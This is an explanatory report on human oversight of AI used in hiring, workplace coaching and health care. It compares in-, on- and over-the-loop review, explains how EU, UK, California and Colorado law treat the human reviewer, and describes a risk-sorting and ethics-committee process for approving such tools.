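# Human oversight and ethics safeguards for AI in HR, coaching and health care

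## What people-facing AI does and where humans can step in

People-facing AI is software that talks to people directly or shapes decisions about a named person. Examples include programs that rank job applicants and chatbots that answer patients' questions about their medicines. Many such systems inform a consequential decision, meaning one that gives, denies or materially changes a person's access to work, care, insurance or a similar good. Others only hold a conversation, but bad advice can also hurt someone.

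The usual safeguard is human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Someone who just works near the system does not count, because oversight has to be assigned. They measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

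### How common these systems are

SHRM, the US association of HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations that used AI in HR. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%. Large employers were more likely to use AI in HR: 60% of those with at least 5,000 staff did, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. These figures are rough because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.

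AI use in HR was much higher in a Singapore survey than in the United States. Salim (2026), in *Nearly half of S’pore employers who use AI in HR do so for recruitment*, reported that the Singapore National Employers Federation polled 1,000 employers in June and July 2026 and found that 740 used AI in HR. Of those 740, 49% used it for recruitment, 45% for managing performance and 15% for employee exits. Part of the gap may arise because smaller firms in Singapore rely on general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which American respondents might not count as AI "adopted" in HR.

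The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US doctors in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had at least one of 17 listed AI applications in their practice, up from 48% in 2024, when the list was slightly shorter. The association's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Doctors mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. Some 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, and 19% to draft replies to patients' messages, about double the share in 2024, while 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

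### Four systems, from input to effect

Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, uses a CV ranker that Kaya and Bogers (2026) describe in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya works at Jobindex). The company holds more than 180,000 CVs. By the time a recruiter opens a vacancy, a model has compared the text of the job posting with the text of CVs, scored each pair and listed the top candidates. The recruiter can work through that list or skip it, and either way can search the database with keywords and filters, build a shortlist and contact the people on it. For an average job, a recruiter views about 106 CVs, clicks on 24 and contacts 23. Candidates can reply whether the job suits them, and Jobindex trains the model on those replies.

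The recruiter can act when she decides whether to use the list, when she picks from it and when she searches beyond it. These steps protect only the people whose CVs she sees, and she views roughly one CV in 1,700. A good candidate with a low score reaches her only if a manual search turns up the CV, so manual search protects that candidate better than even the most careful review of the list. Some employers let AI carry out decisions with no human intervention, which the Singapore survey found mostly in high-volume or routine tasks such as CV screening. People can then act only beforehand, when they set the criteria, or afterwards, if a rejected applicant complains.

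In Gaube and colleagues' worked example, a decision aid for clinicians analyses a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights regions that may show bleeding and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags and the images and decides what to do. The tool affects the patient through that decision, which may result in a missed bleed, a late diagnosis or unnecessary treatment. The doctor can overrule the output for that patient. Beyond the individual case, a senior radiologist can audit past decisions, and a safety officer can watch for drift, a change in the model's accuracy over time. The clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. If the hospital also lets the tool decide which scans doctors read first, some of its effect on patients occurs before a doctor has looked at their scans.

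A coaching chatbot replies to an employee within seconds, and she may act on the answer the same afternoon. If she types that her manager keeps overruling her in meetings, a language model generates a reply from her words, the earlier conversation and any instructions the vendor and the employer have written. The employer can shape those instructions in advance, set up an alert that brings in a human coach or counsellor, if one is on duty, when a message suggests a crisis, and have someone read transcripts later. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes this kind of later review in education, where tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. Later review scales well because no tutor has to be present when the student types, but the student has already received the answer by then. In coaching, an employee who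 complains about her manager may also not want anyone at the company to read the transcript.

That leaves the user as the only person who checks a reply before it has an effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that commercial chat services warn of mistakes and tell users to verify important information, which leaves much of the oversight to users. The employee can at least judge whether the advice fits her manager, but a patient who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't know enough to judge the answer.

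A chatbot for patients otherwise works the same way. The patient describes a symptom, reads the reply, and takes a pill, goes to hospital or stays at home. Staff can again act through the instructions, the alerts and the transcripts. With a small design change, they can also act before the patient sees the reply: the model only drafts it, and a clinician edits and sends it. Many patients, though, use general chatbots that no clinic has offered them. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of doctors thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, and only 8% said that most of their patients told them so.

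### In, on and over the loop

"Human in the loop" has a mixed ancestry. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces it to aviation, to autonomous weapons and to machine learning, where people label data and correct outputs, which may be why people now use it so loosely. Three terms need to stay apart:

- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect.
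- **Human on the loop:** the system acts, and a person watches and can intervene.
- **Human over the loop:** people set the system's limits and review aggregate results, not single cases.

Other writers classify human oversight a little differently. For instance, *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a "human in command", who holds ultimate authority over the system.

The kind of human oversight an organisation can use depends on how fast the AI's output takes effect, how many outputs there are and whether anyone can undo the result.

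| System | Time before it affects someone | Volume | Can anyone undo it? | Oversight that is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | Until the recruiter contacts candidates | A database of 180,000 CVs | Until someone else gets the job, if anybody notices | In the loop for the shortlist, over the loop for the scores |
| Coaching chatbot | Seconds | Every message from every user | Partly; she may already have acted | On the loop through alerts, over the loop through transcripts |
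| Clinical decision aid | Until the doctor decides | One patient at a time | Often not | In the loop for each patient, over the loop for drift |
| Patient chatbot | Seconds | Every message from every user | Not if she has taken the wrong dose | On and over the loop; in the loop only if staff send the replies |

The ranker scores too many CVs for people to check every score. At ten seconds a CV, reading the whole Jobindex database would take 500 hours for every vacancy. By contrast, a hospital can have a doctor check the AI's result for a head scan because someone would have read the scan anyway.

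*AI and Human Oversight* recommends a human in the loop where risk is high or medium and a human on the loop where it is low. This rule is sensible but can be hard to apply to patient chatbots, because the risk may call for a human in the loop when replies are too fast for one. A clinic that wants staff to approve every reply has to accept slower answers. Otherwise, it has to limit the chatbot to topics that are low-risk enough for a human to monitor without approving each reply.

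*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) also describes how each form of oversight can fail. People in the loop start to rubber-stamp under time pressure, people on the loop lose vigilance or tire of alerts, and people over the loop discover harm to individuals late. The book imagines a reviewer at a lender who handles about 300 AI proposals a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The book therefore recommends combining the forms according to the stakes, with a person approving individual cases only when they exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

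Reviewers rubber-stamp partly because they lack time and partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough independent checking. Researchers studied this bias in flight crews and other groups well before the current generation of AI, and experiments have since found it in medicine too. Darapaneni and colleagues consider it worst in high-volume settings, which are also where organisations most want to automate. Even diligent, well-trained reviewers can show it, because another check usually is unnecessary, and feels that way, when a system has been right the last two hundred times.

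### Guardrails, reviewers and who controls them

A guardrail is a fixed limit, set in software or policy, on what a system may do, say or be used for. Examples are the Jobindex search screen's hiding of candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from recruiters, and a hospital committee's rule that doctors may use a tool only on certain groups of patients. A reviewer is a staff member who checks an output before or after it affects someone. A software guardrail applies the same way however many cases there are, but it covers only what somebody foresaw. A reviewer can notice unusual cases that no rule describes, but review takes time, costs wages and is subject to automation bias. It makes sense to use guardrails for the known dangers and save the reviewer's attention for the rest.

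Who can set a guardrail depends on who controls the software. The provider develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people. If an employer buys a recruiting agent from the software firm Workday, the employer is the deployer and Workday is the provider. The employer can restrict the tool, staff the reviews and switch it off. It generally cannot retrain the model, so it needs a working channel for reporting faults to the provider. A small firm that pastes CVs into ChatGPT is also a deployer, even if it does not think of itself as one. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, the firm has no hiring safeguards beyond those it adds itself. Jobindex uses its ranker on its own candidates and trains it on their replies, so it seems to hold both roles.

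### What the human is for

Employers in Singapore reported that 85% of nearly 3,000 HR uses of AI required human confirmation or sign-off, and 97% had named someone with the authority to change a decision. These figures establish that a person is present, but not that the person improves anything. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" is increasingly used to suggest safety without describing what the human does, much as greenwashing suggests care for the environment.

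A better description of human oversight starts with its purpose. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, found that even policymakers who require a human rarely say what they want that human to accomplish. The paper lists nine possible roles, some unrelated to accuracy, such as slowing a process down or preserving jobs. In hiring, coaching and care, most designs aim for some mix of catching errors, supplying context, carrying responsibility and treating the person with respect.

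Catching errors is the most familiar purpose of human oversight. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that, without human involvement, flagged people for benefit fraud, sent them automated questionnaires and, if they didn't reply, charged them and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of these findings to be wrong. Human review was a poor safeguard, since 44% of the findings were still wrong when a person had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap between these rates doesn't cleanly measure what the reviewers added.

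People may need to supply context even when the output contains no error. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate doesn't apply to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A second expert checking the calculation would approve it, but the patient's own doctor would notice the problem if she knows the patient and has time to think about him.

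An organisation may also want a person to answer for the outcome, which can do real harm if the system is badly designed. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Its navigation system showed which station controlled the steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system across its destroyers, as Crootof and colleagues recount. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs blame without the authority or information to prevent the failure. The lender's reviewer, who has 96 seconds per case, is in that position.

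Treating applicants with respect takes more than correcting an AI's errors. A rejected applicant may want someone to hear her out and give her a reason, and a recruiter who silently corrects a ranking does neither, however accurate the correction. A kind HR officer who phones her and listens does treat her as a person, but if the officer has no power to reopen the case, any mistake remains uncorrected.

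## What the law asks of the human in the decision

A person's part in a decision can determine which legal duties an organisation has. Under data protection law in the EU and the UK, and the new state rules in California and Colorado, the special duties on automated decisions mostly do not apply if a person genuinely made the decision. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classes some uses of AI as high-risk whoever makes the final decision, and for those uses it requires the deployer to assign a capable person to oversee the system. An employer with a good reviewer can therefore avoid most of the duties on automated decisions and still be fully subject to the AI Act.

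Much of this law has yet to take effect.

| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | In force since 2018 |
| UK test of meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| AI Act, ban on emotion recognition at work | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for employment | From 2 December 2027 |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | From 1 January 2027 |
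| California SB 947, discipline and dismissal | From 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is online recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It then needs safeguards, which usually include a way to bring in a human.

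Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, token human involvement does not count, so an employer cannot avoid the article by having a clerk press "confirm" on each rejection. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data.

The problem is harder when one company produces the score and another acts on it. A German bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the bank a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found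 that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried that OQ would otherwise have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, which could explain the score, while the bank could not.

The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning also applies to hiring. If a vendor's customers nearly always follow its scores, the vendor could be making decisions about applicants in the legal sense, even though it never hires anyone. The court set no percentage for "strongly", but an employer can at least gauge its managers' reliance on the scores by counting how often they depart from them, which few seem to do.

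### The AI Act's overseer

The AI Act's high-risk uses include recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation based on behaviour or personal traits, and the monitoring of workers' performance. A provider can avoid the high-risk classification by showing that its system does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal traits such as likely performance at work. A CV ranker profiles applicants, so it remains high-risk even if a recruiter reviews its list carefully.

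Two articles then divide the work of oversight. Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider has to build the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk, and tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace.

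The oversight duties in Article 14 are less demanding than "human in the loop" suggests. An overseer must be able to reverse an output, but no one has to check every rejected CV before the rejection takes effect. An employer screening many CVs could probably comply by having someone monitor the system and intervene when needed (a "human on the loop"). The Act is stricter about certain systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data, where two people must confirm a match. The provision on automation bias is also weak, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still show it.

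The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU published in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety legislation, such as many medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. According to Orrick, a high-risk employment system that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 falls under the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A private employer that buys a ranker in 2026 and does not substantially modify it could use it for years without Article 26 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

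Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and human review does not make them legal. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers job applicants as well as staff. A tool that rates a candidate's enthusiasm from her face during a video interview is therefore illegal even if a manager watches the whole recording and ignores the rating. The highest fines are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

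The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. It therefore probably doesn't cover a coaching chatbot that guesses an employee's mood from the words she types, but it may well cover one that analyses her tone of voice. The Commission also reads the medical exception narrowly, so an employer can't use it to scan staff for signs of burnout.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

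The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the version of Article 22 that the UK had inherited from the EU. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The UK restricts such decisions less than the EU does. A British employer can use them on most legal grounds if it informs people and lets them contest the result, although tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

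The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has treated human involvement as meaningful only if reviewers weigh the system's recommendation against other factors and can go against it. In 2026 the ICO's work on automated decisions turned to recruitment, where employers have to apply this test at every stage. If software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter then carefully reads the remaining 100 files, she is meaningfully involved in those 100 decisions but not in the 900 rejections.

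### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations use the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for systems that process personal information and replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. Software need not be clever to qualify: the National Law Review notes that even a spreadsheet can be ADMT if it takes over the decision. A system substantially replaces people when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without "human involvement", and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, breaks that phrase into three requirements. The human reviewer must:

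1. know how to interpret and use the output
2. review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business that meets all three is not using ADMT, so it does not have to give applicants the notices, explanations or opt-outs that the rules require for ADMT. Smaller employers are often not covered anyway, because the rules apply only to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

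Meaningful human review needs information, competence, authority and time. The test covers the first three, but the rules set no minimum time for a review. The lender's reviewer, who has 96 seconds per case, might have excellent training and full authority to say no. It is doubtful that she can "analyse" other relevant information in that time, but a business could argue that she can.

A separate statute, SB 947, is stricter about discipline and dismissal. From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system for either, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). A human reviewer must verify the system's decision independently, using information from outside the system. If software flags a warehouse worker for slow packing, a supervisor who only rechecks the same dashboard has not met this requirement. She would need other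 information, such as whether the conveyor was broken that week. Employers may still rely primarily on the software, but they must then notify employees.

SB 947 is the only one of these laws that requires outside information before a decision can be made. This seems sound, because a reviewer who has only the software's inputs has little chance of noticing what those inputs leave out.

### Colorado's presumption

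Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect with SB 26-189, the ADMT Act, in May 2026. The new act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. It covers technology whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome. Zweifel-Keegan points out that this includes tools that only guide or assist a person.

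The act excludes some everyday software. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* lists databases, spam filters and tools that organise information for human review. It also lists general chatbots, if nobody presents or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids such use. The small firm that pastes CVs into ChatGPT does intend to use it for consequential decisions, so it presumably can't rely on this exclusion.

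An employer could easily claim that a score was only one small factor among many. The state's attorney general therefore adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that put the burden of proof on the employer. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if two things are true:

- it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person
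- the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process.

In practice, if a recruiter saw the score, the law treats it as having affected the decision unless the employer shows otherwise. Hiding the score from the hiring manager may not help if a recruiter has seen it, because the rule refers to the deployer, which is the employer as a whole.

The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided and what that person did. Staney gives the main items:

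- an independent review of substantial information other than the AI output
- the time reasonably necessary for that review
- the authority to carry it out
- expertise in the subject
- a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The list includes everything in California's test except knowing how to interpret the output, and it adds time as a requirement. The bigger difference is that a Colorado employer must have evidence. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

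The attorney general's draft of August 2026 offered two possible standards, which differed mainly in how hard it would be to rebut the presumption, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026), the presumption in that draft also depended on the output matching the final outcome. A manager who went against the ranking might never have triggered it. The adopted text is stricter on this point, because her disagreement is only one piece of evidence for rebutting the presumption.

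PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) confirmed on 2 December that the Department of Law had adopted the rules, while Staney wrote a day later that they were not yet final. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and a court order bars the state from enforcing the law until two weeks after the judge rules. But Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that xAI sued over the 2024 law, which the legislature replaced a month later. Both accounts treat the order as covering the new act. An employer that plans to ignore the January deadline because of the order should first ask a lawyer to read it.

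Even when enforcement begins, companies' legal exposure under the act will be limited. Only the attorney general can bring a case, a company has 60 days to fix a violation, and rejected applicants get no new right to sue. The presumption determines only whether the act covers a tool, so an employer that rebuts it can still lose a discrimination case.

### One hire under every law

Suppose eight people apply for an accounting job. A vendor's tool scores each of them based on their CV. The manager sees the scores, interviews all eight and hires the candidate with the second-highest score.

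| Law | Does her part count? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, so Article 22 does not apply | She follows the scores in nearly every hire |
| UK | Probably | The interviews are a formality |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The tool is high-risk whatever she does | Only the age of the tool, if nobody has substantially modified it |
| California privacy rules | Yes, if she meets all three requirements | She does not know what the score measures |
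| California SB 947 | The law does not cover hiring | She uses a score to dismiss someone |
| Colorado | The score presumably influenced her, but the employer can probably rebut this | Nobody kept a record of the interviews |

Colorado's rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at each AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can likely rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If she hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

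Choosing the second-ranked candidate gives the employer only limited evidence of human judgment, because a manager who let the tool rule out the bottom six, and interviewed them only out of politeness, could have made the same choice. The evidence is weaker still if the tool labels the top two "strong match", since hiring either of them is then consistent with its output. A record of many hires is more informative, though not conclusive, since a careful manager will often agree with a good score. The manager's interview notes are better evidence, especially if they give reasons for the choice that could not have come from the CVs.

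She could fail California's first requirement for a reason that doesn't apply to the others. Suppose she thinks the score measures accounting skill, when it actually measures how closely the wording of a CV matches the job advertisement. Even if she interviews everyone and has full authority to choose, she fails the test if she relies on the score without knowing how to interpret it. This is easy to fix. Somebody has to explain the score to her, which means the vendor also has to explain it to the employer.

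The result changes most if 200 people applied and the tool forwarded only eight to the manager. She still interviews everyone she is sent, but no person made a decision about the other 192. Their rejections therefore look solely automated under the GDPR and UK law, and in California the tool has replaced human decision-making. Colorado's act would very likely cover them too, because the tool narrowed the field and the manager did not independently review those applicants. Her careful interviews protect the employer only against complaints from the seven people she met and turned down.

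Almost none of this changes what the AI Act requires. From December 2027, the employer would need a trained overseer with real authority in both versions of the story. If the tool had scored the candidates' facial expressions, using it would already be illegal.

### What businesses and consumer groups dislike

Business groups argue that Colorado's rules are too broad. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected in July that counting any factor that is more than trivial sets a far lower threshold than California's, and that companies operating in both states would face conflicting rules. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, argued that in credit decisions, the stricter of the two August standards would count nearly every model output involved in a decision process as material, even where independent factors had driven the decision.

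This objection also has some force against the adopted rules. A manager who glanced at a score and forgot it has to produce the same evidence as one who agonised over it. But the burden is light if she already keeps interview notes, and rebutting the presumption frees the tool from the act's duties for that decision. The burden is heavier for employers that never recorded how they chose. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, remembers people asking recruiters how fast they chose a candidate, but not asking them to show how they chose.

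Under this list of evidence, a decision that departs from the tool's output helps the employer, so a cautious legal department could encourage managers to overrule the tool occasionally just to create a record. Some of those overrides would make the decisions worse.

Commenters also objected to the timing. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should have at least twelve months after the final rules are published, and that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of the costs. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's association, asked for enforcement to start in January 2028. The attorney general offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that this statement is not binding and defines neither "egregious"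 nor "intentional". The criticism is fair because employers received the rule only six weeks before the act takes effect, although the court order has given them some extra time in practice.

By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly urged Colorado to strengthen its rules. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified at the hearing in October. Privacy and labour groups had already lost a similar argument in California, where an earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The regulator dropped those words in 2025 despite the groups' protests.

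These groups worry that a company can escape the law by adding a reviewer. In the Singapore survey, employers reported human sign-off for 85% of their uses of AI in HR, which gives an idea of how often they could claim to have one. California's test should exclude the emptiest sign-offs, but the employer is the first to judge whether its own reviewer passes. If it decides that she does, it will send no notice, and an applicant who never learns that a tool scored her cannot dispute that decision. Colorado's presumption reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since an employer confident of its rebuttal can also send no notice until the attorney general asks to see the evidence.

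## Sorting planned uses and running an ethics review

An organisation has the most freedom to change or reject an AI system before signing a contract. The review begins with a list of the AI already in use. Someone then sorts the uses by the harm they could do, and a committee that can reject them examines the riskier ones.

### Finding the tools already in use

People can't review AI tools they don't know about. Some doctors aren't sure which AI tools their practice offers, and many health care providers say they are unaware of their organisation's AI policies, according to Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026).

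Purchasing records show only some of the tools. Staff also open free accounts, claim small subscriptions on expenses, or start using an AI feature that a vendor has added to software the organisation bought years ago. Expense claims and login records will reveal some of these, and the IT department can ask each vendor what it has added. Staff have to report the rest, and they may keep quiet if they expect punishment. A recruiter who has pasted CVs into ChatGPT for a year should be able to report it during an announced amnesty and get an approved alternative.

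Listing uses works better than listing products. ChatGPT carries little risk when it drafts job adverts but a lot when it ranks applicants, so it needs two entries. Each entry should give the provider, the version, the task, the people affected, the data and a named owner. The Joint Commission, the main US accreditor of hospitals, expects hospitals that seek its new AI certification to keep a similar registry and track changes to the products.

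The list of planned uses also needs a limit on what it includes. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that people had asked him whether AI in laundry washing machines must go through governance. He left the decision to the hospital but said his own answer was no, because a washing machine makes no clinical decisions. An employer can set its limit by asking whether a tool talks to people or influences decisions about them.

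### Sorting by what could go wrong

Four questions are enough for a first sort:

- **Severity:** could a wrong output cost someone their health, care, job or income?
- **Reversibility:** is the effect hard to undo?
- **Visibility:** would an error go unnoticed in ordinary work?
- **Vulnerability:** are the people affected ill, distressed, very young or so dependent on the organisation that they can't easily object?

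A simple way to combine the answers is to count the yeses. Zero means low risk, one or two means medium, and three means high. If all four answers are yes, the committee should refuse the use as proposed. Any use that could kill someone should rank at least high, whatever the count. These cut-offs are untested judgements, but they focus discussion between the sponsor and the committee on four specific answers instead of a general feeling of risk.

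| Use | Severe? | Hard to undo? | Easy to miss? | Vulnerable people? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting job adverts | No | No | No; staff read them | No | Low |
| Chatbot for practising difficult conversations at work | Rarely | Yes, once she has acted | No; she knows her manager | Yes; some will be in distress | Medium |
| CV ranker that picks the shortlist | Yes | Yes, once someone else has the job | Yes; nobody reads the rejected CVs | Not as a group | High |
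| Aid that flags bleeding on head scans | Yes | Yes | No; a doctor reads the scan anyway | Yes | High |
| Coaching chatbot that reports each employee's mood to her manager | Yes | Yes; the manager can't forget it | Yes; she never sees the report | Yes; she confided in it and needs her job | Refuse |
| Chatbot that tells patients to change a dose | Yes | Yes | Yes; few patients can judge the advice | Yes | Refuse as proposed |

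The dose chatbot may well be accurate. Its sponsor could resubmit it with a trial showing that patients are at least as safe with it as without it. The sponsor could also propose a version in which a clinician sends each reply, with tests showing that clinicians catch the chatbot's mistakes. Better accuracy would not make the mood reports acceptable, because a more accurate report reveals more of what the employee said in confidence. The EU's ban on emotion recognition probably wouldn't stop these reports if the chatbot reads only typed words, so the committee may have to. Uses that the law bans outright should be ruled out before sorting.

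The result depends on who will be affected as well as on the software. The same CV ranker would get four yeses and be refused if it were used in a scheme that finds jobs only for people with serious disabilities.

Health systems have a more detailed tool from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, patient groups and technology companies. In September 2026, CHAI (2026) released the third version, which rates a system low, medium or high on a series of factors before procurement and shows where a fuller assessment is needed. Slides in CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) give definitions from the second version. That version's eleven patient-safety factors include the four above in some form, plus others such as the time available to intervene and the breadth of potential harm. A scheduling chatbot, for instance, rates medium for distance from the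 patient because it affects access to care indirectly.

One of CHAI's factors is human review, and a system rates low on it if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts. This is reasonable if the expert catches errors, but at this stage the sponsor has only promised a reviewer. It is safer to sort the use as if it had no reviewer, and to consider the reviewer later as a safeguard that needs its own evidence. The four questions also leave out how likely an error is, because before local testing the only estimate usually comes from the vendor.

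### Who reviews, and who can refuse

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance that the Joint Commission and CHAI published in September 2025, suggests that a hospital's AI governance team include executives, clinicians and specialists in compliance, IT, safety reporting and privacy, along with people who reflect the needs of staff, patients and caregivers. For an employer, it could be enough to have someone from HR, a lawyer or data protection officer, an IT security specialist, a person who does the work in question and an employee representative. In Germany, the works council already has a legal right to a say over technology that can monitor staff.

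Applicants are harder to represent because they don't belong to the organisation. A recent hire or a disability organisation could stand in for them. A single patient or worker among eight managers may find it hard to object, so it is better to include two, send them the papers in advance and pay them for their time.

The manager who wants the tool should present the case, answer questions and leave before the committee decides. The chair should not be someone whose budget or bonus depends on the rollout. The committee also needs written authority to reject the tool. If the chief executive can overrule a rejection, she should have to give the board written reasons for doing so. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance has no rule on managers who sponsor a tool and does not give the review team a veto, but it recommends regular reports to the board.

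Every approved system needs an owner, who should be a person rather than a department so that there is someone to call. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) recommends that health systems define who owns and answers for the risks of a clinical AI tool throughout its life. The owner should be able to suspend the system without asking its sponsor. Before the owner leaves, a named successor should take over.

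The Joint Commission considered specifying who must sit on the committee for its certification, but dropped the idea. Walders explained that in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. The flexibility is sensible, but even a clinic with six staff can have one person propose a tool and another approve it. Sorting uses by risk also keeps the work manageable. The owner can register a low-risk use and go ahead, two committee members can review a medium-risk one, and the full committee meets only for the rest.

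### Questions for the sponsor and evidence from the vendor

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) puts the justification of the use in "Phase 0", before anyone evaluates a vendor. This order is right, because people who have already seen an impressive demonstration tend to look for a problem that the product could solve. The committee should ask the sponsor:

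1. What problem does this solve, and would something simpler solve it?
2. Who could it harm, including people who never see it?
3. How would anyone find out that an output was wrong?
4. Who reviews the outputs, how many minutes do they have for each, and what can they change?
5. How will the people affected learn about the system and challenge a result?
6. What data does it need, and what else may the vendor do with them?
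7. What result would make the organisation switch it off?

Answers like "A recruiter checks everything" are common for the third and fourth questions. The committee can test them by working out how much time the recruiter has for each CV. If the tool scores 2,000 CVs a week and she has five hours to check them, she has nine seconds for each.

Vendors should have to supply evidence before hospitals sign a contract. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask how the vendor tested the tool for its intended use, whether it will validate the tool on a sample resembling their own patients, which biases it looked for and in which populations, and what risks and limits are known. Much of this information fits on a model card, a short standard document describing a system's purpose, data, performance and weaknesses.

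An employer can ask a CV ranker's vendor for the same things, plus a plain statement of what the score measures. The employer should see bias tests by group and results for jobs and applicants like its own, with the number of people behind each percentage. The contract should give the employer notice before the model changes, access to the logs, the right to audit, and a way to get its data back when it leaves the vendor. An employer has good reason to reject a ranker if the vendor will not say what its score predicts.

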